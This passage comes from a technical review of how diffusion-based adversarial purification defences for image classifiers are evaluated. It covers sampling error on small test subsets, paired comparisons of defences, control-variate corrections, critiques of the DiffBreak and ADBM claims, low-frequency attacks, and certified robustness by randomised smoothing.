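| Lee and Kim, CIFAR-10 | 512 | 46.84% | ±4.3 |
| Du and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 510 | 41.76% | ±4.3 |
| Kassis and colleagues, CIFAR-10, majority vote | 256 | 39.45% | ±6.0 |
| Du and colleagues, ImageNet | 100 | 22% | ±8.1 |
| Yeh and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 64 | 64.06% | ±11.8 |

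These intervals account only for the choice of images. The interval around DiffPure's original robust accuracy of 70.64% runs from about 67% to 75%, but later attacks reduced that accuracy to below 50%, so sampling error explains only a small part of the overestimate.

Halving the interval takes four times as many images. At an accuracy near 46%, an interval of ±2 points takes about 2,400 images, and testing all 10,000 gives ±1. The ±1 matters only for estimating the defence's accuracy on new photographs of the same kind, because testing every image leaves no sampling error in the accuracy on the test set itself.

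The formula is unreliable when accuracy is near zero. If a defence fails on all 100 images in a subset, the formula gives ±0, but the defence's accuracy on the full set could still be as high as about 3%. When a defence fails on all $n$ images in a subset, a rough upper limit on its full-set accuracy is $3/n$.

Very small subsets can give badly misleading results. Du and colleagues attacked DiffPure on their 510 images and also on a set of 60, which they used to study how repeatable the results were. Accuracy was 41.76% on the 510 images and 56.67% on the 60, with apparently the same attack and fifty purifications per image. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about one time in fifty, so other settings may have differed too.

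### What the ± in a results table measures

The ± that many papers print after the robust accuracy does not cover all of the uncertainty. Lee and Kim report 46.84% ± 1.44 for DiffPure, where 1.44 is the standard deviation over five runs on the same 512 images. It measures how much the result varies with the random draws in the attack and the defence. It does not measure how much the result would change on other images, because every run uses the same ones.

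The two kinds of error add up in a simple way. Suppose image $j$ counts as correct in a share $q_j$ of all possible runs, and let $\bar q$ be the average of these shares. Then the squared standard error of a single run splits into two parts:

$$\frac{\bar q(1-\bar q)}{n}=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(q_j)}{n}+\frac{\operatorname{mean}\big[q_j(1-q_j)\big]}{n}$$

The variance of accuracy measured on a random subset of test images comes from sampling error, which exists because some images are harder to defend than others, and from run-to-run spread. Averaging over $R$ runs divides the run-to-run part by $R$ but does not reduce the sampling error.

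For Lee and Kim's result, the standard error of one run is 2.21 points, which is a variance of 4.86. Run-to-run variation accounts for $1.44^2=2.07$ of this, leaving 2.79 for sampling error. After five runs, the total variance is $2.79+2.07/5=3.21$, so the standard error is 1.79 points and the 95% interval is about ±3.5. Treating the printed spread as the only error would give ±1.3. The split is approximate because five runs don't measure the spread very precisely.

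Nie and colleagues report 70.64% ± 0.39. That margin of 0.39 points is equivalent to two images out of 512, and the sampling error alone is about five times as large.

Purifying each finished image many times, like repeating the run, does not reduce the error from testing on few images. With fifty purifications per image, the results of Du and colleagues' three attacks on the same 60 images had a standard deviation of only 1.67 points, but the standard error from using so few images was still about 6.4 points.

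For a fixed amount of compute, attacking new images reduces the total error more than repeating the attack on the same ones. Five runs on 512 images require as many attacks as one run on 2,560 images, but with Lee and Kim's figures, the five runs give an interval of ±3.5 points and the single larger run gives ±1.9. Repeating the attack on a small part of the set is still useful for measuring the run-to-run spread.

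### DiffPure's check on its own subset

Nie and colleagues tested whether their 512-image subset was representative. They used it to run AutoAttack on 25 adversarially trained networks, and compared the results with the full-set accuracies on RobustBench.

| Dataset and perturbation | Networks | Average change on the subset | Range of changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ | 11 | +1.2 points | −0.10 to +3.01 |
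| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ | 10 | 0.0 points | −0.88 to +1.68 |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ | 4 | +1.6 points | +0.71 to +2.93 |

They conclude that the gap is below 1.5 points for most networks and that the ranking stays the same. The gap is that small for 16 of the 25 networks, but the claim about ranking isn't quite right. Two networks trained for $\ell_2$ robustness score 66.44% and 66.09% on the full set but 66.41% and 67.77% on the subset, which reverses their order. Two more pairs swap if networks trained with and without extra data are ranked together.

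The formula predicts gaps of this size, since the standard error for these networks is about 2.1 points. The check therefore shows that the 512 images are an ordinary random sample, but not that they are enough to rank defences a few points apart.

The check also covers only static networks. DiffPure may fail on different images than an adversarially trained network does, and nobody ran the full attack on all 10,000 images to find out. Comparing clean accuracy on the subset with clean accuracy on the full test set takes little compute and can help an evaluator spot an unusual subset. Du and colleagues' 510 CIFAR-10 images look normal by this measure. With one purification, DiffPure classified 88.82% of them correctly without an attack, and Nie and colleagues measured 89.02% on the full test set.

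The 100 ImageNet images that Du and colleagues used look easier than average. With a WideResNet-50-2 classifier, DiffPure's clean accuracy was 82% on these images and 71.16% in Nie and colleagues' test on the full set. A gap this large would occur less than 2% of the time with a random set of 100, although the two implementations may also differ. Easier images should favour the defence, so they don't explain why Du and colleagues measured such low robust accuracy.

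### Comparing two defences on the same images

In Nie and colleagues' check, ten of the eleven networks did better on the subset than on the full set under the $\ell_\infty$ attack on CIFAR-10, because the subset happened to contain slightly easier images. Much of the sampling error therefore cancels when two networks are compared on the same images.

The eleven changes have a standard deviation of only 1.1 points, so the difference between two of these networks on the subset is off by about 1.5 points. It would be off by about 3 points if each network had its own random subset. Using the same images for every network therefore reduced the error about as much as testing each one on four times as many random images would have.

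To analyse such a comparison, the evaluator needs only the images on which the defences disagree. Let $b$ be the number that only the first defence gets right, and $c$ the number that only the second gets right. Score each image as 1, −1 or 0 according to whether only the first defence, only the second, or neither one alone is correct. The average score is the difference in accuracy, $(b-c)/n$. The average squared score is $(b+c)/n$, because every disagreement contributes 1. The variance of the scores is the second quantity minus the square of the first, so the standard error of the difference is

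$$\mathrm{SE}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{(b+c)-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

The error is smaller when the defences agree more often. The evaluator can also test whether a lead could be due to chance. If the two defences are equally good, each disagreement is like a fair coin toss, so the evaluator can calculate how often fair tosses would split at least as unevenly as $b$ and $c$.

Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure and the best comparable static network on the same 512 images. DiffPure's 2022 lead of about 5.4 points is therefore about 28 images, or roughly 362 correct against 334. The paper reports only totals, so the number of images that only one of the two classified correctly is unknown, but it must be between 28 and 328.

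| Images on which they disagree | Only DiffPure right | Only the static network right | 95% interval for the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 (the minimum) | 28 | 0 | ±2.0 |
| 60 | 44 | 16 | ±2.9 |
| 120 | 74 | 46 | ±4.2 |
| 224 (if their failures were unrelated) | 126 | 98 | ±5.7 |
| 328 (the maximum) | 178 | 150 | ±6.9 |

The lead is larger than the sampling error if the two defences' results differ on fewer than about 200 images. That seems likely because some photographs are hard for any classifier, but it isn't certain because a purifier and an adversarially trained network work very differently. A list of the 512 results for each defence would have shown how many differ.

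### How small a gap can a subset detect?

Kassis and colleagues used a smaller set of 256 images. Under majority vote, DiffHammer beat AutoAttack against DiffPure by 1.17 points, or three images. Even if the attacks disagreed on only those three images, the most favourable case for DiffHammer, two equally strong attacks would produce such a one-sided result a quarter of the time. The gap is therefore little evidence that either attack is stronger.

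Even if all the disagreements go in the same direction, at least six are needed for significance at the usual 5% level. The smallest detectable gap is therefore 1.2 percentage points with 512 images, 2.3 with 256 and 6 with 100. In practice the disagreements never all go one way, so the gap has to be larger.

The same reasoning applies to the 11-image gap between their exact and surrogate gradients. The gap would be significant only if the two attacks had different outcomes on 25 images or fewer. With random purifications and votes over ten copies, the outcomes could easily differ on more.

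When any failure counted, DiffHammer left 26 images correctly classified and AutoAttack left 44. If both attacks used the same 256 images, they disagreed on at most 70. Even with 70 disagreements, two equally strong attacks would produce a split this uneven only about 4% of the time, so DiffHammer was probably the stronger attack under that scoring rule.

An evaluator can plan for this. The next table gives the number of images needed for an 80% chance of detecting a true gap between two defences with accuracies near 46%. The middle column assumes the defences disagree on a fifth of the images.

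| True gap | Both defences tested on the same images | A separate random set for each defence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 3,900 | 9,700 each |
| 5 points | 620 | 1,560 each |
| 10 points | 150 | 390 each |

A shared set of 512 images is therefore enough to detect gaps of more than about five points. Many of the improvements claimed for new purifiers and attacks are smaller than that.

### Fixed subsets, fresh subsets and copied baselines

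Comparisons between papers usually lack the advantage of shared images. Lee and Kim followed Nie and colleagues in using a fixed random set of 512 images, but they don't state that the images are the same. For two separate sets of about 512 images, the 95% interval for a difference is about ±6 points. The results of 46.84% from Lee and Kim, 45.83% from Li and colleagues and 43.53% from Du and colleagues differ by less than that, so we can't tell from them which of the three attacks is strongest.

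On ImageNet, Du and colleagues' result for DiffPure on 100 images was 14.7 points below Lee and Kim's on 512, with an interval of ±9.4 points for the difference. Sampling error probably doesn't explain the whole gap, but the true difference could be anywhere from about 5 to 24 points.

Copying a baseline from a leaderboard creates the same problem. Nie and colleagues tested the best static network on their own images and found that DiffPure led by 5.4 points. If they had used that network's full-set accuracy from RobustBench, 63.44%, the lead would have appeared to be 7.2 points. They rightly re-ran most of the baselines, but their largest reported gain on ImageNet, 7.68 points with a small vision transformer, uses a baseline copied from another paper. Their ImageNet subset was easier than the full set for all four networks they checked, so some of that gain may come from the images.

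Publishing the image indices prevents most of these difficulties. Later evaluators can then test their own defence on the same images, or choose different ones and pool the results, so that two evaluations of 512 images cover 1,024. Publishing a random seed is less reliable, because the same seed can select different images in another version of the software. Publishing the result for each image as well is better still, because anyone can then count the images on which two defences differ.

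Some evaluators take the first images in the test set, as Liu and colleagues did with the first 1,024 of CIFAR-10. This is easy to reproduce, and it works if the dataset is in random order. ImageNet's validation images are often stored by class, with 50 in each, and the first 512 would then cover only 11 of the 1,000 classes.

### Tuning on the images used for the final score

A fixed subset becomes less trustworthy the more often researchers use it to make choices. Suppose a designer tests six equally robust noise levels once each. With a run-to-run spread of 1.44 points, the highest of the six scores will be about 1.8 points too high on average. Repeated runs reduce this error, but the winning setting may still suit these images better than it suits other images.

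Nie and colleagues varied the noising time $t^*$ randomly from one purification to the next, hoping that more randomness would improve the defence. A small variation raised robust accuracy from 70.64% to 72.14%, and a larger one lowered it to 69.21%. They suggest there may be a best amount of variation. But the improvement is about eight images, and the spread between runs was 1.45 points for the better setting, so it could easily be due to chance.

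Tuning an attack can create the opposite bias. Picking the attack that gives the lowest robust accuracy on a set of images, and reporting that accuracy, slightly underestimates the defence's robustness. This is usually a minor problem compared with using a weak attack, but it grows with the number of attacks tried.

The remedy is to make all choices on one set of images and report the result on another. A subset of 512 leaves more than 9,000 CIFAR-10 test images to draw from. A hundred images are enough to discard clearly bad settings. If accuracy on the second set is noticeably different, the evaluator should report that figure rather than tune again.

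### Choosing images that are already correct

Attackers often skip images that the model misclassifies without an attack, since these are already errors. This is harmless as long as the evaluator counts the skipped images as errors. If the evaluator leaves them out of the total, robust accuracy goes up. For a defence with 89% clean accuracy, it could rise from 46% to about 52%.

This may have happened with DiffAttack. Du and colleagues quote its original evaluation, in which one diffusion purifier had 100% clean accuracy and 54.69% robust accuracy. In their own tests, a purifier of that type had 85.69% clean accuracy with one purification. The simplest explanation is that the original evaluation included only images the defence had already classified correctly. In that case, robust accuracy on all images would be about 47%.

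Selecting images by difficulty in any other way, such as choosing clear photographs or a few easily distinguished classes, has a similar effect. An evaluator can have good reasons for doing this, but the result then applies only to images of that kind.

### Getting more from a few expensive attacks

When each measurement takes a lot of work, a standard way to estimate an average is to use a control variate, a second measurement that is easier to make and related to the first. Here, the control variate could be an attack that needs less computation, which the evaluator runs on all 10,000 images while running the full attack only on the random subset.

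A natural candidate is an attack on a version of DiffPure that uses one deterministic denoising step and is nearly as robust as the full version. With 200 iterations and 20 runs per gradient, attacking all 10,000 images takes 40 million denoising steps, about a fifth of the number Li and colleagues needed to attack the full purifier on 512 images.

Suppose an evaluator does this and finds the following (the numbers are invented).

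| Result of the cheap attack | Share of all 10,000 images | Images in the subset | Still correct under the full attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image still correct | 42% | 225 | 193 (85.8%) |
| Image misclassified | 58% | 287 | 43 (15.0%) |

Without any correction, robust accuracy on the subset is 236 out of 512, or 46.1%. But 43.9% of the subset survived the cheap attack, compared with 42% of the full test set, so the subset is slightly too easy. The evaluator can correct for this by giving each group its true share:

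$$0.42\times0.858+0.58\times0.150=0.447$$

The corrected estimate is 44.7%, with a 95% interval of ±3.1 points instead of ±4.3. Without the correction, an interval that narrow would have required about 1,000 images.

If $\rho$ is the correlation between the two attacks' results on individual images, the correction multiplies the squared standard error by about $1-\rho^2$.

| Correlation | 95% interval at 46% with 512 images | Equivalent number of images without correction |
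|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±4.3 | 512 |
| 0.3 | ±4.1 | 560 |
| 0.5 | ±3.7 | 680 |
| 0.7 | ±3.1 | 1,000 |
| 0.9 | ±1.9 | 2,700 |

The changes in Nie and colleagues' check imply a correlation of roughly 0.7 between the results of adversarially trained networks. The correlation between DiffPure and a shortened version of itself could be higher or lower, and the evaluator can measure it on the subset. Results without any attack are a much weaker control. With 89% clean and 46% robust accuracy, the correlation between these results and those under the full attack is at most about 0.32, which helps as much as adding around 60 images to the subset.

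Using a weak attack in this way doesn't make the defence look more robust, because the full attack still determines the estimate. The weak attack only corrects for an unrepresentative subset. If its results have almost no correlation with the full attack's, the correction barely changes the estimate.

Stratified sampling uses the low-compute attack's results earlier, to decide which images get the full attack. If the low-compute attack produces a perturbed image that fools the full defence, that image doesn't need a second attack. If this happens for 3,000 of the 10,000 images, the evaluator can draw all 512 images for the full attack from the remaining 7,000. If the defence still classifies 66% of those correctly, robust accuracy is $0.70\times0.66=46\%$, with an interval of ±2.9 points. For a randomised defence, the evaluator should first confirm the 3,000 successes on fresh purifications.

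In active testing, the evaluator chooses images one at a time. A statistical model predicts how uncertain the outcome is for each remaining image, and the evaluator is more likely to attack the uncertain ones. To correct for this preference, the evaluator weights each result, so an image that was three times as likely as average to be chosen counts a third as much. The method can save many attacks if the predictions are good. If they are poor, the defence can fail on an image for which success was predicted to be almost certain. Such an image was unlikely to be chosen, so its result can count twenty times as much as a normal one. For a few hundred images, correcting the estimate from an ordinary random subset is simpler and harder to get wrong.

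## How much robustness is left when the evaluation is sound?

DiffPure retains roughly 40% to 48% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against attacks within the 8/255 limit that use exact gradients and enough random runs. Researchers disagree about the value of this remaining robustness. Kassis and colleagues conclude that current diffusion purification is "not a viable response" to adversarial examples. Li and colleagues measured a similar accuracy and used it as the baseline for a better purifier.

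### What DiffBreak's theorem proves

The usual case for purification is that the purifier can only return natural images. Kassis and colleagues quote a formula from Chaowei Xiao and colleagues for the probability that the purifier turns an input $x$ into an image $\hat x$:

$$\Pr(\hat x\mid x)\;\propto\; p(\hat x)\,\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\alpha\,\|\hat x-x\|^2}{2(1-\alpha)}\Big)$$

Here $p$ is the density of natural images and $\alpha$ is the share of the signal left after noising. A likely output must be plausible as a photograph and close to the input. The formula assumes a perfect denoiser, but a real one can make mistakes on inputs that an attacker has chosen.

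The theorem in *DiffBreak* is about an attacker who lowers the classifier's confidence in the correct label, averaged over random purifications. Let $M_y(\hat x_0)$ be that confidence for a purified image $\hat x_0$, and let $\tau$ be the path of images that leads to it. The proof writes the attacker's objective as an integral over all paths and differentiates it:

$$\nabla_x Q=\int \big[1-M_y(\hat x_0)\big]\,\nabla_x\, p(\tau\mid x)\,d\tau$$

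For any path, the classifier's term doesn't depend on $x$, so the perturbation acts only by changing how likely each path is. The proof shows that averaging backpropagated gradients over several purifications, as EOT does, estimates this same gradient. Kassis and colleagues conclude that the attack targets the denoiser instead of the classifier and turns the purifier into a generator of adversarial images.

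The algebra supports a weaker conclusion. The proof also uses a second expression for the gradient, which the chain rule expands to

$$\nabla_x Q=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[J^{\top}\,\nabla_{\hat x_0} M_y(\hat x_0)\big]$$

where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the purifier. The classifier's gradient is back in the formula, so whether the attack "targets" the denoiser or the classifier depends on which expression we choose.

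We can check this with a defence that only adds Gaussian noise to the image, so it has no denoiser to corrupt. The same proof still works, because the perturbation shifts the distribution of noisy images while the classifier's term stays fixed.

The theorem also doesn't quantify the damage an attack can do. It would apply even to a purifier whose output barely depends on its input, and an attack on that purifier would achieve almost nothing. The theorem establishes that a smooth purifier is open to gradient attacks because it is differentiable. This shows that the natural-image argument doesn't guarantee robustness, but only experiments can show how much robustness is left.

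### What survives on ImageNet and under larger votes

Kassis and colleagues attacked 256 ImageNet images with exact gradients and a perturbation limit of 4/255. They ran AutoAttack for 100 iterations with 16 runs per gradient, and tested eight purified copies at a time.

| Purifier and classifier | Clean, one copy | Attacked, any of eight wrong | Clean, majority of eight | Attacked, majority of eight |
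|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, WideResNet-50-2 | 74.22% | 12.11% | 77.02% | 29.69% |
| DiffPure, DeiT-S | 73.63% | 21.09% | 77.34% | 32.81% |
| GDMP, DeiT-S | 69.14% | 20.70% | 75.00% | 32.83% |

The any-failure results of 12% to 21% exaggerate the attack's effect. The defence already misclassifies more than a quarter of clean images on a single try, and the attack gets eight new tries at every iteration.

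The majority results are more informative, and a second group's measurement supports one of them. Du and colleagues averaged fifty copies per image and found 34% accuracy for DiffPure with the same WideResNet-50-2. They used 100 images, so their 95% interval is about ±9 points, which includes the majority result of 29.69%. Nie and colleagues had reported 44.39% for this classifier in 2022, so the better attacks lowered the measured accuracy by roughly 10 to 15 points.

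Voting over more copies preserves more accuracy. Kassis and colleagues varied the number of copies on CIFAR-10, using a WideResNet-70-16 classifier and an $\ell_\infty$ perturbation limit of 8/255.

| Copies per vote | DiffPure, clean | DiffPure, attacked | GDMP, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.06% | 35.16% | 8.59% |
| 10 | 91.02% | 39.45% | 16.8% |
| 128 | 92.19% | 47.72% | 32.81% |

Accuracy rose even though the attack on the 128-copy vote used better gradient estimates, averaged over 128 runs instead of ten. Purifying 128 copies in parallel took 26.5 seconds, about five times as long as purifying one.

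Some of the rise comes from the scoring. The attack stops at the first lost vote, and an image that the classifier usually gets right is much less likely to lose a vote of 128 copies by chance than a vote of ten. Chance therefore affects the 47.72% less than the two lower results. Du and colleagues' 41.76%, from fifty fresh copies of each finished image, is about six points lower, but sampling error alone could produce that gap.

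### An attack with smooth changes

Kassis and colleagues then switched to low-frequency perturbations, using an attack adapted from UnMarker, a method for removing hidden watermarks from images. The attack adds a change $\delta$ to the image and passes the result through a chain of smoothing filters $F_K$. Each filter replaces every pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, and the attacker can choose different weights $K$ for each pixel. The filters give less weight to neighbours of a very different colour, which keeps edges sharp.

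No limit applies to individual pixel values. The attack instead uses LPIPS, a distance $d$ that compares two images through the internal features of a neural network and roughly follows human judgements of similarity. It minimises

$$\ell\big(F_K(x+\delta)\big)+c\,\max\{d(x,F_K(x+\delta))-0.05,\;0\}$$

where $\ell$ falls as the classifier moves towards a wrong label. The second term is zero while the distance is at most 0.05 and becomes a heavy penalty above that. The attack discards any result that exceeds the limit.

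| Dataset | Classifier | DiffPure, attacked | GDMP, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 0.00% | 0.39% |
| ImageNet | WideResNet-50-2 | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| ImageNet | DeiT-S | 0.00% | 0.39% |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-28-10 | 2.73% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-70-16 | 3.13% | 0.39% |

These scores come from majority votes over eight copies on ImageNet and 128 on CIFAR-10. True accuracy could be about 1% even when the measured result is 0 out of 256, but sampling error could not plausibly change the conclusion.

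A simple linear denoiser shows why smooth changes survive purification. Take some pattern of light and dark, and let $S$ be its typical strength in photographs and $\sigma^2$ the strength of the added noise, both measured as variances. The best linear denoiser keeps a share

$$\frac{S}{S+\sigma^2}$$

of the pattern. Photographs contain a lot of broad shading and much less variation from one pixel to the next. If a smooth pattern is typically 100 times as strong as the noise, the denoiser keeps 99% of it. If a fine pattern is a tenth as strong, it keeps 9%. A perturbation with the same pattern gets the same treatment.

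Gaussian noise is equally strong in smooth and fine patterns, although Kassis and colleagues say that it masks fine changes more easily. Fine changes are easier to remove because the denoiser has learned that broad shading usually belongs to the picture and pixel-level speckle usually doesn't. A diffusion model is not linear, but it learns from the same photographs. Voting doesn't help much against a smooth perturbation, because the perturbation survives in nearly every copy and the copies fail together.

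Smoothness is probably not the whole explanation. An exact gradient passes through the denoiser, so ordinary PGD should already favour patterns that survive it. The new attack also removes the 8/255 limit, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. Running the filters under both the old and new limits would separate them.

### Is this a fair refutation?

The $\ell_\infty$ limit is a rough substitute for "looks the same to a person", and a real attacker has no reason to stay within it. Purification's supporters also claim that it handles unforeseen attacks. To test this, Nie and colleagues ran DiffPure against geometric distortions and reported 55.0% accuracy. When Kassis and colleagues ran that type of attack with exact gradients, it defeated every purified classifier, though it visibly damaged the ImageNet images. DiffPure's advantage against unforeseen attacks therefore also depended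 partly on weak gradients.

The weak point is the claim that the new perturbations are imperceptible. Kassis and colleagues take the LPIPS threshold of 0.05 from research on watermarks and image matching, and support it with sample images instead of a new study with human viewers. LPIPS is itself a neural network, and the attack optimises against it, so a low distance is weaker evidence that people won't notice the change than it would be for an ordinary distortion.

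The test also doesn't show that purification is worse than the alternatives, because an attack that defeats every defence can't rank them. The attack reduced accuracy to 0.78% on an adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10, apparently with DiffPure in front of it.

So the low-frequency attack is strong evidence against using DiffPure where an attacker can make any change a viewer might overlook. It doesn't lower the robustness estimate for perturbations within 8/255, because the attack isn't restricted to that limit.

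### Training the denoiser on perturbed images

DiffPure uses a diffusion model trained without adversarial images. It relies on the added noise to make adversarial and clean images look alike, but at the usual noise level they remain quite different. Li and colleagues' purifier, ADBM, trains the denoiser to correct for that difference.

Suppose the attacker adds $\delta$ to a clean image $x_0$. At the highest noise level $T$ that the defence uses, the noised image is

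$$x_T=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_T}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_T}\,\big(\varepsilon+r_T\,\delta\big),\qquad r_T=\sqrt{\frac{\bar\alpha_T}{1-\bar\alpha_T}}$$

An ordinary diffusion model learns to predict only the Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$, so subtracting its prediction leaves the adversarial perturbation $\delta$ in the image. ADBM learns to predict $\varepsilon+r_T\delta$, so subtracting its prediction removes both the noise and the perturbation. The coefficient $r_T$ is about 2.9 at DiffPure's usual noise level.

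The perturbation has to disappear gradually over the denoising steps. At a lower noise level $t$, the training input contains a smaller multiple of $\delta$, and the target changes to $\varepsilon+r_t\delta$ with

$$r_t=r_T^2\,\sqrt{\frac{1}{\bar\alpha_t}-1}$$

which reaches zero when no noise remains. Li and colleagues derived this schedule so that $\delta$ cancels out of the denoising formula. The defence can then run without knowing the perturbation, using the same sampling methods as DiffPure.

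Each training step works as follows.

1. Draw a clean image, a noise level and a sample of Gaussian noise, and keep all three fixed for the step.
2. Denoise the noised image in one go and pass it to the classifier, whose weights never change.
3. Use three iterations of PGD to find a perturbation within 8/255 that raises the classifier's loss on the denoised image.
4. Update the denoiser to predict the noise and the scaled perturbation together.

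Keeping the random draws fixed makes EOT unnecessary during training and accounts for most of the method's gain over DiffPure. The full method averaged 53.5% robust accuracy over three attack types, compared with 49.1% for DiffPure. The average fell to about 50% when Li and colleagues let either the noise level or the noise vary, or generated perturbations without the classifier.

ADBM gained 4.4 points on average under Li and colleagues' own strong attack. The reported spread is about two points for each defence, so the gain is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The gain was 3.9 points with two denoising steps and 3.5 with one.

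Adding more noise to DiffPure improved robustness to $\ell_\infty$ attacks by a similar amount but lowered clean accuracy to 87.89%. ADBM kept clean accuracy at 91.9%, so training improved the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy.

Li and colleagues also prove that if ADBM's training loss is at most $\lambda$, one-step purification satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat x_0-x_0\|^2\;\le\;\frac{(1-\bar\alpha_T)\,T}{\bar\alpha_T}\,\lambda$$

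Purification would be perfect if the training loss were zero, but the loss can't reach zero because noise destroys some of the image. The loss also describes perturbations found during training, while an attacker looks for new ones afterwards. The bound is a reason to expect improvement on average, but it doesn't guarantee anything about the worst case.

Liu and colleagues also trained the diffusion model to remove adversarial perturbations, which raised DiffPure's accuracy by about seven points under their long attack. Two groups have found gains of roughly five to seven points against $\ell_\infty$ attacks with different versions of the same idea.

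### Which claims have other groups tested?

The next table compares evaluations that used checkpointed gradients on CIFAR-10 with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255. The defence's own developers ran the evaluations in the first two rows, and another group ran the rest.

| Defence | Tested by | Runs per gradient | Final score | Images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADBM | Li and colleagues | 20 | one copy | 512 | 47.7% |
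| DiffPure with extra training | Liu and colleagues | 20 | probably one copy | 1,024 | 55.76% |
| DiffPure | Du and colleagues | 20 | average of 50 | 510 | 41.76% |
| DiffPure | Kassis and colleagues | 128 | majority of 128 | 256 | 47.72% |
| DiffPure with Langevin steps | Li and colleagues | 20 | one copy | 512 | 43.75% |
| GDMP | Li and colleagues | 20 | one copy | 512 | 22.07% |
| GDMP | Kassis and colleagues | 128 | majority of 128 | 256 | 32.81% |
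| Likelihood-based purifier | Li and colleagues | 20 | one copy | 512 | 13.28% |
| MimicDiffusion | Kassis and colleagues | 128 | majority of 128 | 256 | 25.78% |

The Langevin version repeats a noisy sampling procedure during purification, and the likelihood-based purifier adjusts the image to raise its probability under the diffusion model. Both, like GDMP and MimicDiffusion, were meant to improve on DiffPure. Li and colleagues tested three of these four methods, and none beat plain DiffPure on average across all three attack types.

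Mitch Hill, who led the development of the energy-based defence, also worked on Du and colleagues' attack on it, so the attack is not an independent test. But he had little reason to exaggerate the defence's weakness.

Newer proposals need the same scrutiny. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Random Sampling for Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification*, make the denoising more random. At each step their purifier, DiffAP, predicts the clean image $\tilde x_0$ and then adds entirely new noise:

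$$x_{t-1}=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\tilde x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\varepsilon_t$$

A deterministic sampler reuses the noise it has just predicted instead of adding new noise. In tests using PGD with EOT and five denoising steps, Zhang and colleagues found that robust accuracy rose steadily as they increased the share of new noise from zero to one. They report an advantage of more than 20 points over earlier purifiers.

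Some of this rise may come from noisier gradients, which weaken an attack with a fixed number of runs per gradient. Repeating the test at the most random setting with several times as many runs per gradient would help show how much. Li and colleagues' results are another reason for caution, since their five-step random sampler was 11 points less robust than the deterministic one. The two groups used different samplers and amounts of noise, so the results don't directly contradict each other.

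DiffAP also guides $\tilde x_0$ towards the input at every second step. If the guidance uses squared distance, it moves the predicted image part of the way back to the input. An attacker can easily differentiate this step, as long as the attack code keeps the direct path from the input.

Yeh and colleagues train a purifier to push images past the clean original, further from the decision boundary. When they used the true labels to move CIFAR-10 images ten steps in this direction, accuracy under attack was 99.86%. A real defence doesn't know the true label, so they trained DISCO, a purifier that re-estimates each pixel's colour, to imitate the push. Its accuracy under BPDA rose from 47.37% to 56.34% with one step and 59.94% with three. Lee and Kim had already reduced ordinary DISCO's accuracy to zero with exact gradients, so a gain measured with BPDA is weak evidence of robustness.

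In *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models*, Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025) blur the image slightly and restore the detail with a diffusion model trained to sharpen images. They report that this is on average 44 times faster than existing diffusion defences. "Gradient-free" means that the defence computes no gradients when it runs, but an attacker can still differentiate through both the blur and the diffusion model.

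A preliminary result from Dai and colleagues shows how fragile some adversarial images are. After AutoAttack had fooled an ImageNet classifier, converting the images back to whole-number pixel values restored 38.25% accuracy, and blurring restored 55.85%. Rounding changes each value by less than one level out of 255, so many of these images had only just crossed the decision boundary. Their defence relies on this sensitivity, but an attacker who knows about the blur can look for perturbations that survive it, most obviously smooth ones.

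### Guarantees that don't depend on an attack

Certified robustness avoids the problem of weak attacks by proving that no perturbation below a certain size can change the prediction. Randomised smoothing gives such a proof for a classifier that adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image and takes a vote. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, derived the standard bound. If the correct label wins in a share $p>\tfrac12$ of all noisy copies, it stays the winner for every perturbation with Euclidean length below

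$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve.

This is because a perturbation only shifts the centre of the noise. In the worst case, all the noisy copies with the correct label lie on one side of a flat boundary, and the perturbation moves the input straight towards it. The label's share of the copies then falls to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\|\delta\|/\sigma)$, which stays above one half until $\|\delta\|$ reaches $R$. The argument holds for any classifier, including one that contains a denoiser.

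Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2023) used this in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*. They put a pretrained diffusion model in front of an existing classifier and denoised each noisy copy in one step. Without retraining either network, they certified 71% accuracy on ImageNet for $\ell_2$ perturbations of length up to 0.5.

Nobody can compute $p$ exactly, so the defender estimates it from a sample. If all $n$ copies receive the same label, we can be 99.9% confident that $p$ is at least $0.001^{1/n}$, so the sample size limits the radius even then. The last column below uses DiffPure's usual CIFAR-10 noise, which is equivalent to $\sigma\approx0.17$ on a pixel scale of 0 to 1.

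| Copies, all with the same label | Largest certified radius | With DiffPure's noise |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.003 σ | 0.0005 |
| 100 | 1.50 σ | 0.26 |
| 1,000 | 2.46 σ | 0.42 |
| 10,000 | 3.20 σ | 0.54 |
| 100,000 | 3.81 σ | 0.65 |

DiffPure with majority voting is a smoothed classifier of this kind, so it has a guarantee if the vote is large enough, but a vote over ten copies certifies practically nothing. Certifying one image with 10,000 copies and a hundred denoising steps per copy takes a million denoising steps, compared with 400,000 forward steps for Li and colleagues' attack. A one-step denoiser needs only 10,000 steps, and certification needs no backward passes.

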